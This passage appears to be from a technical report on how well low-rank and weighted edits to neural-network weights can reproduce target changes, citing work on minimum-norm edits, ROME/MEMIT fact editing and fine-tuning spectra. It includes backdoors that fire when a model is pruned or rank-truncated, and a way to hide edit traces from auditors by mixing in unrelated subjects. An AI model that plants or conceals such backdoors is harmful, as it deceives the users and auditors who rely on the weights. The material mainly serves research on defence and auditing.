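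Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*, instead look for the single pair of matrices whose Kronecker product best fits the Fisher matrix, a gradient-based estimate of the loss's curvature. In some layers of a Llama 2 model, one pair left a noticeable part of the curvature unexplained, but two-sided weighting still helped a lot. When they compressed BERT, an older language model, to rank 250, it averaged 0.75 on language-understanding tasks with these weights and 0.65 with plain truncation.

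A better estimate of the curvature does not always give a better result. Thoma and colleagues compressed a vision transformer using three estimates. The one that ignored relations between different image patches had the lowest cosine similarity to the Fisher matrix, 0.12, and produced a model with 75.9% accuracy. The second had a similarity of 0.13 but an accuracy of only 67.0%, and the third had 0.17 and 77.2%. Weighted capture is therefore also a proxy. Solgi, Madinei and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM*, prove to first order that input-weighted layer errors limit the change in a network's loss. But their bound multiplies each layer's error by the largest amplification in every later layer, so it can be very loose.

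Ye, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Cores Need Task Signal*, apply whitening to fine-tuning. They use the gradient of the new task's loss to choose 16 input and 16 output directions for each edited matrix, fix those directions, and train only the 16 by 16 matrix that connects them. In this report's terms, they project the target that a quadratic model of the loss predicts from the gradient. On a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, whitening the gradient before truncation raised average accuracy over 11 tasks from 78.3% to 83.0%. Ordinary LoRA reached 83.3% but trained 7.37 million parameters instead of 36,864. Capping the number of trainable parameters therefore only weakly limits an attacker who can choose directions well, although the fixed directions also take up storage.

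Ye and colleagues used only the diagonals of the two weighting matrices, Σ and G. Full matrices, estimated from 128 to 256 examples, gave worse results on all three tasks where they tried them. A hidden basis may therefore have some effect on low-rank attackers after all. A thorough rotation makes the diagonal entries within each matrix nearly equal, so diagonal whitening would do almost nothing, and an attacker would need the full matrices and probably more data. This is a conjecture, because Ye and colleagues tested only models in their original coordinates.

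### A separate weight for every entry

An attacker might also estimate the curvature of the loss separately for each weight. The loss then becomes the sum of W_ij(M_ij − M*_ij)² over all entries, where W_ij ≥ 0 comes from the curvature estimate for that entry. Diagonal and block edits are no harder to find than before, since it is still best to copy the target's values into the entries the attacker may change. An attacker who may change any s entries does best by copying the target entries with the largest W_ij(M*_ij)².

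Low-rank edits become much harder to find when each entry has its own weight, because whitening would have to scale each entry by its own factor, which generally changes a matrix's rank. Dutta and Li (2015), in *On a Problem of Weighted Low Rank Approximation of Matrices*, note that the problem has no closed-form solution in general. Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, prove that it is NP-hard even at rank one. A fast method that always solved it would therefore give fast methods for many other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

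Their proof encodes a known hard problem. In a table of workers and tasks, an entry is 1 if the worker can do the task and 0 otherwise. The problem is to choose a group of workers and a set of tasks so that every chosen worker can do every chosen task, with as many worker–task pairs as possible. After reordering the rows and columns, the chosen pairs form a rectangle of ones, and a matrix with ones in that rectangle and zeros elsewhere has rank one. The proof gives each 1 in the table a weight of 1 and each 0 a very large weight. The best rank-one approximation must then stay close to zero wherever the table has a 0, so it covers as many ones as it can under that constraint. Its error is almost exactly the number of ones outside the largest rectangle, so anyone who could compute this error accurately could solve the original problem.

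The theorem gives a defender little security because it concerns worst cases and very high accuracy (within 2⁻¹¹(mn)⁻⁶ of the optimum for an m by n table of zeros and ones), and an attacker may be satisfied with much less accuracy. It does mean that gradual improvement can stop at a poor edit. Gillis and Glineur give a 3 by 3 example with four local minima, whereas every local minimum of the unweighted problem is global.

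Zero weights can also mean that no best edit exists. Suppose the target's rows are (1, ?) and (0, 1), where ? has weight zero. The rank-one matrix with rows (1, 1/ε) and (ε, 1) has an error of ε², which can be made arbitrarily small but never zero. As the error shrinks, the unweighted entry 1/ε grows without limit. Limiting the size of the edit would rule out such large entries.

Several special cases remain tractable. Diagonal G and Σ produce weights of the form W_ij = s_i t_j, and multiplying row i by √s_i and column j by √t_j turns the problem into an ordinary truncation. Dutta and Li discuss a case in which k columns share a large weight and the rest have weight 1. As the large weight grows without limit, the edit has to match those k columns exactly. If they are linearly independent, the best edit uses the remaining rank, r − k, to approximate the part of the other columns that the first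 k cannot reproduce. *When Can We Solve the Weighted Low Rank Approximation Problem* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for weight tables with few distinct rows and columns. Under further conditions on the rank and the target, the algorithm comes within any fixed percentage of the optimum in a time that grows only slightly faster than the matrix's width.

### Weights from a limited sample

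An attacker has to estimate Σ from examples. Let the columns of X be the hidden states on n examples, so the estimate is XXᵀ/n. With G equal to the identity, the sample error is ‖(M − M*)X‖²/n. Directions orthogonal to every sampled hidden state get a weight of zero, so the data don't determine what the edit does along them. If n is smaller than the width, such directions always exist, so XXᵀ has no inverse and the last step of the whitening recipe fails.

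Parkina and Rakhuba avoid the inverse. Let the columns of U_r be the first r output directions in the singular value decomposition of M*X. Their solution is

M = U_rU_rᵀM*.

The edit U_rU_rᵀM* is optimal because U_rU_rᵀM*X is the best rank-r approximation to M*X, and no edit M of rank r can produce a product MX of higher rank. In unseen directions, the edit matches the target as closely as the r chosen output directions allow. For example, suppose the target has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the sample contains only the hidden state (0, 1). The rank-one solution has rows (0.6, 1) and (1.8, 3). It reproduces the target's second column exactly and has a plain capture of 68%. Setting the unseen first column to zero would fit the sample equally well but capture only 50%.

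Even when the inverse exists, computing it can introduce large errors. Earlier methods first form a Gram matrix, XXᵀ, whose singular values are the squares of those of X. Parkina and Rakhuba give the example of a matrix X with rows (1, 1) and (0, √ε), where ε is so small that the computer rounds 1 + ε to 1. The inner products of its columns should form the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1 + ε), but the computer stores four ones. The smaller singular value of X, about √(ε/2), is therefore computed as zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a singular value of about 0.00017 can be lost this way, although the format can store far smaller numbers.

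They found the same problem in real models. For a query matrix in a one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, two methods based on the Gram matrix XXᵀ had large errors at every rank. The alternative is to compute a QR decomposition, Xᵀ = QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is triangular. The first r output directions of M*Rᵀ match those of M*X, and one can compute R by processing X in pieces, without forming the Gram matrix.

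These errors can also affect fine-tuning. CorDA chooses the starting point of a LoRA edit by inverting XXᵀ. In one comparison, it reached an average accuracy of 60.9%, while Parkina and Rakhuba's version, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic, reached 75.4%. They tuned a scaling factor separately for each method, so numerical error may not explain the whole gap. Ordinary LoRA reached 75.0%, which suggests that a weighted starting point adds little when training can still change the directions.

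To deal with scarce data, Parkina and Rakhuba add a plain Frobenius penalty and minimise

‖(M − M*)X‖² + μ‖M − M*‖².

This is the same as adding √μ times the identity to X as extra columns, so every direction gets a weight of at least μ and the same inversion-free formula applies. As μ shrinks to zero, the solution M_μ approaches the unpenalised one, M₀. If σ_r and σ_{r+1} are the r-th and next singular values of M*X, and they differ, then

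‖M₀ − M_μ‖ ≤ 2μ‖M*‖₂²‖M*‖ / (σ_r² − σ_{r+1}²),

where ‖M*‖₂ is the target's largest singular value. The bound is weak when the two singular values are close, because a small penalty can then change which directions the edit keeps.

In the opening example, where X is diagonal with entries 1 and 10, the bound for a rank-one edit is about 0.63μ. The actual solution keeps the second coordinate until μ reaches about 11.4, then switches to the first, which the plain norm favours. A moderate penalty therefore protects against unseen directions while keeping the benefit of the weighting. When Parkina and Rakhuba compressed a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the penalty improved accuracy on all seven test tasks, by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points.

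## The smallest edit that changes chosen outputs

An attacker may care only about a model's outputs on a few inputs, such as its answers to certain questions. Many different edits can produce those outputs, so the attacker has no single target change M* to approximate and instead looks for the smallest edit that works. A limit on edit size only scales down the best approximation to a known target, but it can make chosen outputs impossible to produce if every edit that produces them is too large.

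### The minimum-norm edit

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the smallest such edit to a single layer. Let the columns of X be the hidden states that enter the layer on the chosen inputs, and the columns of ΔZ the shifts that the attacker needs in the layer's outputs. The edit M must satisfy MX = ΔZ, and the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm is

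M = ΔZX⁺,

where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. If the columns of X are linearly independent, X⁺ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

This edit is also a projection. If T is any edit that works, then ΔZX⁺ = TXX⁺, where XX⁺ projects onto the span of the hidden states. As with the fixed set of training examples earlier, this projection does not change T's outputs on the chosen inputs. It removes only a part of T that is orthogonal to the rest, so T cannot be smaller than ΔZX⁺.

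An exact solution exists only if the shifts are consistent. For example, if one hidden state is twice another, its shift must also be twice the other's. If the shifts are inconsistent, the formula gives the smallest edit among those that minimize the squared error.

For a single input with hidden state x and required shift Δz, the edit and its norm are

M = Δz xᵀ/‖x‖² and ‖M‖ = ‖Δz‖/‖x‖.

With x = (3, 4) and Δz = (1, −1), the edit has rows (0.12, 0.16) and (−0.12, −0.16), and its norm is √2/5, about 0.28. No smaller edit M can produce Δz, because the length of Mx is at most ‖M‖ times the length of x.

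The rank of the edit is at most the number of inputs whose outputs change. Each unchanged input contributes a column of zeros to ΔZ, so with k altered inputs ΔZ has rank at most k, and multiplying it by X⁺ cannot raise the rank. An attacker can change three answers and preserve 500 others exactly with an edit of rank at most 3, provided the 503 hidden states are linearly independent. A limit on rank is therefore a weak defence against someone who wants to change only a few specific outputs.

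### Working back from the model's output

Attackers choose outputs of the whole model, but the formula requires a shift in the output of one layer. Evans and Tanner find that shift by running the later layers backwards from the desired final output. This works if the later layers are locally invertible, meaning they have an inverse near their current values, and if the desired output lies where that inverse is defined.

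Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, is invertible. The theorem still applies to ordinary ReLU, which is not invertible, if its inputs are positive both before and after the edit. Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values into one, have no inverse either. The attacker can pick any values that pool to the desired result, and the formula then gives an edit that works but may not be the smallest. The same applies when the edited layer is wider than the final output, because many layer outputs then lead to the same result.

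### Closing a margin

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The margin m is the gap between the highest logit and the runner-up. Suppose the attacker edits the last layer, so that its outputs are the logits themselves. To close the gap with the shortest possible shift, the attacker lowers the leading logit by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2. This shift has length m/√2, so the smallest edit has norm

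m/(√2‖x‖).

In the example above, the shift (1, −1) closes a margin of 2, and the formula again gives 2/(√2 × 5) = 0.28. A slightly larger edit in the same direction changes the class.

Evans and Tanner also prove a lower bound that needs no inverse. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the logits with respect to the weights, which means that an edit of norm t moves the logits by a distance of at most Lt. To change the class, the difference between two logits must change by at least m. That difference changes by at most √2 times the distance the logits move, so

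m ≤ √2 L‖M‖, or ‖M‖ ≥ m/(√2L).

An edit M to the last layer changes the logits by Mx, whose length is at most ‖M‖‖x‖. Hence L = ‖x‖, and the lower bound equals the norm of the edit just constructed. The bound also holds for other architectures and for edits to several layers at once, but it is usually looser in those cases.

In earlier layers, the minimum-norm formula can overstate how large an edit an attacker needs, because it sets a target for every logit in advance. Suppose a layer's outputs z₁ and z₂ become the logits z₁ and 10z₂, and the second class leads the first by 2. The attacker could close this gap with the logit shift (1, −1), which requires a layer shift of (1, −0.1), with length 1.005. Placing nearly all the change on the second logit requires a layer shift of only (0.02, −0.198), with length 0.199, so an edit about a fifth as large also changes the class.

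### Tests on trained networks

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer leaky ReLU network that sorted points in a plane into four classes. They calculated the smallest edit for one point and one layer at a time, then trained the same layer to change that point's class while penalizing the size of the edit.

| Edited layer | Norm from the formula | Trained edit, light penalty | Trained edit, heavier penalty |
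|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 | 0.043 (class unchanged) |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 | 0.126 (class unchanged) |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 | 0.130 (class unchanged) |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.195 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.406 | 0.112 |

Every edit that changed the class was larger than the formula's value, and the closest were within 7% of it. With an even heavier penalty, all five edits stayed below the formula's values and none changed the class.

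A second experiment used a ten-layer linear network of width 32. Editing more layers together reduced the total norm needed. Allowing edits to more layers can never increase the minimum norm, because the attacker can leave the extra layers unchanged. The effects of small edits on the margin roughly add up, so if k layers are equally sensitive, each has to provide only 1/k of the effect, and the total norm falls to 1/√k of what one layer would need. With 16 such layers, the total norm is a quarter of the single-layer norm, and each layer's edit is a sixteenth. A size limit on each layer is therefore much weaker than the same limit on the whole model.

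The bound also applies to compression, which changes weights too. Some backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off) stay dormant until a user compresses the model. Below a certain amount of compression, the bound shows that the weight change is too small to change the class. For one triggered image and a ResNet18 image classifier, the margin was 2.55 and the estimated L was about 564. Setting the smallest 10% of the weights to zero gave a √2L‖M‖ of 1.61, below the margin, so the backdoor could not activate. At 11%, √2L‖M‖ rose to 5.40, so the bound no longer ruled out a change, but the class did not change until 17%.

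By then the weight change was about 29 times the minimum norm that the bound allows. Pruning removes small weights wherever they are, whereas an attacker can put the whole edit into the most sensitive direction. The 10% threshold depends on L, which the authors estimated from the slope of the logits at the original weights, but a strict guarantee would need a value that holds throughout the change. The threshold is also specific to one model and one image. When they repeated the training five times, the backdoor's success rate at 10% pruning averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 49 points, so the backdoor evidently already fired in some runs.

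Truncating the last layer to rank k allows an exact test. Let δ have a 1 for the leading class, a −1 for the runner-up and zeros elsewhere. The margin then falls by

σ_{k+1}(δᵀu_{k+1})(v_{k+1}ᵀx) + … + σ_n(δᵀu_n)(v_nᵀx),

where the σ's, u's and v's are the singular values and directions that the truncation discards. The class changes if this sum exceeds the margin. In one classifier with a last layer of rank 10, an ordinary image had a margin of 19.24 and lost only 6.00 at rank 6. A triggered image had a margin of 8.21 and lost 16.74 at rank 9, so discarding a single direction was enough to set off the backdoor.

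For Phi-2, a language model of width 2,560, Evans and Tanner replaced the inverse of the later layers with a linear approximation. This approximation suggested that outputs would stay the same down to about rank 1,900, while the more conservative Lipschitz bound gave about 2,100. They describe the first figure as a sensitivity estimate, not a certificate. When they truncated one matrix in every layer at once, a backdoor fired in 99.5% of cases at rank 2,000, compared with 14% at full rank. A rank estimate based on one layer can therefore be too low when many layers change.

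### Leaving other inputs unchanged

The smallest edit for one input also changes the outputs for every other input whose hidden state is not orthogonal to x. An attacker can add those inputs to X with a required shift of zero, but this can require a much larger edit. Suppose a layer has one output, which must rise by 1 for the hidden state (1, 0.1) and stay the same for (1, 0). The only edit that meets both conditions is the row (0, 10), which has norm 10. If the output for (1, 0) were allowed to change, an edit with norm of about 1 would be enough. If the preserved hidden states span the whole space, only the zero edit leaves all their outputs unchanged.

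A softer condition is to change the other outputs as little as possible on average. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) applied this condition to image generators, treating a layer as a memory that stores a value for each input vector. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) derived a closed-form solution and used it to change individual facts in language models. Let the columns of K be hidden states from ordinary text, and let C = KKᵀ. The edit M should minimise ‖MK‖² = tr(MCMᵀ) while satisfying Mx = Δz.

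This is the weighted Frobenius norm again, with C in place of Σ. Whitening turns M into MC^½ and x into C^(−½)x, and the problem becomes the single-input one above. Undoing the whitening gives

M = Δz(C⁻¹x)ᵀ / (xᵀC⁻¹x).

The edit still has rank one, but it now puts more weight on directions that are rare in ordinary text. With x = (3, 4) and Δz = (1, −1) as before, and C diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the weighted edit has norm 0.34 instead of 0.28, but the total squared change on the other inputs falls from 0.23 to 0.15. Reducing side effects therefore takes a larger edit, so a strict size limit also makes them harder to avoid.

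Meng and colleagues call the method ROME, for rank-one model editing. They estimate C from Wikipedia text and take x from the last token of the fact's subject, such as the name of a building. They use gradient descent to find a layer output that makes the model give the new answer, rather than inverting the later layers. On 10,000 test facts, the method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the edited statements from 22.2% to 99.8%, so a rank-one change to a single matrix is enough for many narrow goals.

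*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the single-input formula to defend CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against adversarial images. The edit responds strongly to the typical hidden-state shift that these images cause. It responds weakly to ordinary images because it uses directions in which they have little activity. The system detects suspicious images and then corrects them, which raised average accuracy under attack from 1.0% to 52.3% across 16 datasets.

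### Diagonal edits

A diagonal edit can generally fit only one input exactly. To shift a hidden state x by Δz, the edit must have entries d_i = Δz_i/x_i, which is possible if no x_i is zero. For x = (3, 4) and Δz = (1, −1), the entries are 1/3 and −1/4, and the norm is 0.42. The first input determines every entry, so a second input fits only by coincidence. If the second input must stay unchanged and its hidden state has no zero coordinates, every d_i must be zero. A full matrix of width d can fit d inputs with linearly independent hidden states.

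An attacker limited to diagonal edits can still change one output when the basis is hidden, but the edit must be larger. Suppose the later layers are linear, so that an edit M reduces the margin m by aᵀMx for some vector a. The smallest edit of any form that closes the margin has norm m/(‖a‖‖x‖). A diagonal edit with entries d_i reduces the margin by the sum of a_i x_i d_i, so the smallest one that closes it has norm m divided by the norm of the vector with entries a_i x_i.

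If a and x are orthogonal, the squared length of this list averages ‖a‖²‖x‖²/(d + 2) over random rotations. This follows from the fourth moments behind Choi's diagonal theorem. The diagonal edit must therefore typically be about √(d + 2) times as large as the smallest unrestricted edit, or 64 times at width 4,096. If damage to other abilities grows with the square of the edit's size, as in Watts and colleagues' approximation, the diagonal edit would do about 4,000 times as much damage at equal curvature. But the smallest unrestricted edit is a multiple of axᵀ, which has rank one, so any LoRA attacker can use it, whatever the key.

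### What an edit reveals

Edits with such a simple form leave traces in the weights, which help people who receive a modified copy of a model from someone else. The traces don't stop an attacker who edits a model for private use.

If the original weights are available, subtracting them from the edited ones gives M. Multiplying ROME's edit by C cancels C⁻¹ and leaves

MC = Δz xᵀ / (xᵀC⁻¹x),

so every row is a multiple of xᵀ, the hidden state of the edited subject. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, extend this to MEMIT, which edits many facts at once. The rows of MC then lie in the space that the subjects' hidden states span, and the rank of M generally equals the number of edited facts. To identify the subjects, they take a list of candidates and measure how much of each one's hidden state lies in this space.

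This approach recovered 93% to 100% of the edited subjects on three language models, with 10 to 100 edits at a time, for both MEMIT and a related method, AlphaEdit. The investigator must know the editing method and have a candidate list that includes the true subjects, but a rough estimate of C from 100 text samples was enough for MEMIT. Sun and colleagues present the result mainly as a privacy risk, because an edit meant to erase someone's personal data can reveal whose data it was. The same approach also lets auditors check what an edit changed.

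An editor can hide these traces by mixing unrelated subjects into the edit. With 100 MEMIT edits, the true subjects' average rank among the candidates was 51 without this mixing, close to the best possible 50.5, and 394 with it. The edits succeeded as often as before. If an editor expects an audit, finding no traces is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't edited.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reverse ROME edits using only the edited weights. These edits tend to be strong compared with the rest of the matrix, so they show up in its largest singular values. In GPT-2 XL, the first rank-one piece of the edited matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit. Removing up to 15 of the largest pieces restored the original next token for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. Llama 3 did as well on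 six general language tasks after the reversal as before it. Using known edits as training data, the researchers could also infer the answer a ROME edit had inserted, with up to 99% accuracy.

Less conspicuous edits are harder to undo. For single MEMIT edits, the best reversal rates were 55% in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that a sample of preserved knowledge does not use, so its edits stand out less. Reversing them in Llama 3 required removing 2,162 singular components and worked for only 64% of edits. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) concludes that detectors generalise poorly and that weight edits are difficult to revert without the original model. The conclusion about reverting edits is too pessimistic for ROME but reasonable for AlphaEdit.

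Removing the largest pieces also erases useful edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, therefore shrink only selected entries of the leading singular vectors. They made 100 ROME edits to Llama 3 and tried to reverse 50. On one dataset, 76% of those 50 facts returned to the original model's output, and 84% of the other facts kept their edited output. Only 31% of the others kept it when the leading pieces were removed entirely. Editing the 50 facts back with AlphaEdit did slightly better than selective shrinking on that dataset, at 76% and 91%, but worse on a second.

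Different edits may also depend on the same weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a single mask that switches off some of the weights that ROME and MEMIT edit. The mask reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and more than 70% of new ones, which suggests these methods suppress the old fact instead of overwriting it. Applying the mask during editing reduced the success rate of edits from 98% to 38%.

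## How concentrated real weight changes are

How much of a target weight change a low-rank edit captures depends on the target's singular values. Researchers can measure these values for changes that training makes by subtracting each weight matrix before training from the same matrix afterwards and decomposing the difference, ΔW. They call the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW its energy.

### Three measures of rank

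Almost no singular values of a trained update are exactly zero, so its ordinary rank is close to the maximum and is a poor measure of concentration. Researchers use softer measures instead. Let p_i = σ_i²/(σ₁² + … + σ_d²) be the share of the update's energy in direction i.

- The stable rank is 1/p₁, the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest r at which the best rank-r edit captures at least 90%.
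- The effective rank is exp(−Σ q_i log q_i), where q_i = σ_i/(σ₁ + … + σ_d). This is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after rescaling them to add up to one.

These measures can give very different values for the same matrix. The table compares 100 equal singular values with a spectrum in which the first value is three times as large as each of the others.

| Measure | All 100 values equal 1 | First value 3, the other 99 equal 1 |
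|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 100 | 98.8 |
| 90% energy rank | 90 | 90 |
| Stable rank | 100 | 12 |
| Capture at rank 1 | 1% | 8.3% |
| Capture at rank 12 | 12% | 18.5% |

If a weight change has 100 equal singular values, tripling one of them cuts the stable rank from 100 to 12. The 90% energy rank stays the same because the other 99 directions still hold most of the energy. A rank-12 edit would capture less than a fifth of the energy in this change, so the stable rank can understate the rank an edit needs.

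### Updates compared with noise

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares these measures for fine-tuning updates with their values for random matrices. The random matrices, used as the noise baseline, were the differences between two random initialisations of the same model. The updates came from fine-tuning all the attention and feed-forward weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. The table gives averages over matrices for instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good answers. Ranks are percentages of the maximum.

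| Measure | Qwen update | Qwen noise | SmolLM2 update | SmolLM2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% | 75.5% | 90.8% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 71.6% | 43.9% | 65.9% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Energy in the top direction | 4.2% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0.5% |

The updates are clearly not random, since the top direction of the Qwen update holds about seven times as much energy as it would in noise. Even so, an attacker who had to reproduce this update with a low-rank edit would struggle. A rank-one edit would capture 4.2% of its energy on average, and capturing 90% would take about 54% of full rank. At that rank, the two LoRA factors of a square matrix contain more numbers than the matrix itself.

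Qwen3-0.6B, a released model, falls in between. The strongest 12% or so of the directions in its whole post-training update captured 41% of the update's energy, and the strongest 83% captured 98.9%.

To test whether this shape comes from alignment training, Altaf trained both models on three other kinds of text with the same optimiser settings and number of tokens. On Qwen, the stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum for instructions, 9.3% for Wikipedia articles and 9.4% for Python code. Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled gave the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the energy in the top direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2, a result for which Altaf has no explanation.

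Another control used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Altaf swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs, leaving no overall preference to learn. The model trained on the unswapped pairs preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, and the control did so in 51%. Their stable ranks were almost the same, at 5.3% and 5.5%, so the spectrum evidently does not show what a model learned.

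The weight updates between thirteen pairs of released models, with up to eight billion parameters, had the same combination of strong directions and a long tail. Their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. For Qwen3-8B, the update's stable rank was 8.2% of the maximum, compared with 37.3% for noise. The most extreme values are unreliable because they come from two OLMo 2 updates so small that rounding to the 16-bit number format left 39% and 52% of the stored weights unchanged.

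Altaf's own training runs are also small, with about two million tokens per pass through the data, and the DPO comparison covers only one model. Having a lower stable rank than noise does little to distinguish a fine-tuning update from other weight differences. The difference between two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints had a stable rank of 7.7%, close to the 8.0% of a real fine-tuning update.

### Low-rank training against full training

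LoRA at ordinary ranks often does as well as full fine-tuning, although these spectra suggest it should recover only a small part of what full fine-tuning does. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found both high-rank updates and successful low-rank training in the same model, Llama-2-7B. When they trained all its weights on program code, the 90% energy rank was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank at the first checkpoint and grew with further training. In one query matrix, it was about 2,000 out of 4,096. The next table gives the best scores they report for LoRA at rank 256, which is 6% of full rank, and for full fine-tuning. The code scores are from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and the mathematics scores are from GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

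| Training data | Unique tokens | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 73 million | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics instructions | 103 million | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Raw code | 20 billion | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematical text | 14.7 billion | 20.3% | 29.3% |

LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning on the small instruction sets but did worse on the large text collections. Lower ranks were enough for some tasks but not others. Rank 64 reached 62.4% on mathematics instructions but only 41.7% on code instructions. Biderman and colleagues measured spectra only for the large code run, so the updates from instruction tuning may have had lower rank. They also point out that a low-rank solution could exist even though full fine-tuning usually finds a high-rank one.

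Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. In supervised training on instruction and reasoning data, high-rank LoRA had almost the same loss curve as full fine-tuning. Lower ranks kept pace at first, then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse at rank 256 than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Large batches also raised LoRA's loss more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank did not help.

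Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens whatever led to high scores, needed the least rank. On mathematics problems, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this because each scored answer provides only about one bit of information. Ten thousand problems with 32 answers each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 LoRA edit of Llama-3.1-8B has three million parameters. This limits how much information the edit must store, but does not imply that the edit resembles the update full training would produce.

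Defenders can use low-rank edits too. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, repaired models that refuse harmful requests in English but often comply in other languages. They calculated the edit directly, by whitening and truncation, for a small set of neurons. On Llama-3.2-1B, the rate of harmful responses fell from 28.3% to 15.4% at rank 4 and to 16.2% at rank 512. The ranks in between gave rates of 14.9% to 17.5%, with no trend. But their target comes from a small number of sample requests, and the number of harmful ones already limits its rank, so the result is weak evidence about targets from long training runs.

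### Truncating reinforcement-learning updates

Full reinforcement learning can produce updates of nearly full rank, even though rank-one training can also succeed. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports average update ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum in four models, using a broad definition of reinforcement learning that includes DPO. It also reports that 68.5% to 96% of parameters stayed effectively unchanged in the models studied. Both results need caution, because the rank counts even very weak directions and rounding can make an update look sparse. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in 16 bits, rounding kept 77% to 98% of them from ever changing.

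Measures based on singular value size give more mixed results. *GeoRA* (2026) reports that most of the spectrum of a full reinforcement-learning update lies in relatively few leading components, unlike that of noise. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied robot-control models. In GR00T, one such family, some modules needed only three or four directions per matrix, while the attention and feed-forward updates needed 9.8% to 21.6% of the available rank.

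Several groups have tested how much of such an update matters by discarding all but its strongest directions. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update and scaled it up to the norm of the full update. The resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' reasoning accuracy. This percentage makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a model that could already solve many problems before training would also score well on it.

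*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of the improvement from training that remains after truncation. The models were trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's assessment of them. When the weight changes were truncated to their strongest 1% of directions and enlarged in the same way, the models achieved 120% and 115% of the original improvement on two mathematics competitions, outperforming the fully trained models.

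The enlargement has a surprising effect on capture. If the kept directions hold a share c of the energy, restoring the full norm multiplies them by 1/√c, and the capture becomes

2√c − 1.

This is negative whenever c is below 25%. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, report that the tail holds almost all the energy in the reinforcement-learning updates they examined. If the top direction holds 4% of the energy, the enlarged edit has a capture of −60%. It is farther from the full update than making no edit, yet it preserves nearly all the reasoning ability. Plain capture can therefore be a very poor measure of what an edit achieves.

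### Testing the explanations

One possible explanation is that output error weights the directions unequally, so that a small share of the energy accounts for most of the effect on the output. Directions certainly matter. The real post-training update turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into a working assistant, but when Altaf instead gave the base model a random update with exactly the same singular values, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5% to 5.8%.

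But unequal weights alone cannot easily explain why the enlarged edits work. If the top direction holds 4% of the energy and the other directions have no effect, restoring the norm makes the useful part five times too large. Under a squared loss, the output error would be 16 times what it was without any edit. The explanation can work only if the discarded directions change the outputs in the same way as the top one. Cai and colleagues found some evidence for this, since several of the next-strongest directions also improved reasoning when used alone.

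The behaviour that researchers measure may depend on only a few directions. The truncation results support this for reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, but not for supervised fine-tuning. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* found that truncating supervised updates to their strongest 1% substantially degraded the models. Cai and colleagues also found that supervised updates needed more directions, and in their comparison these updates had norms 10 to 100 times those of reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that supervised training substantially rotates the leading singular directions of the pretrained weights, whereas reinforcement learning hardly moves them.

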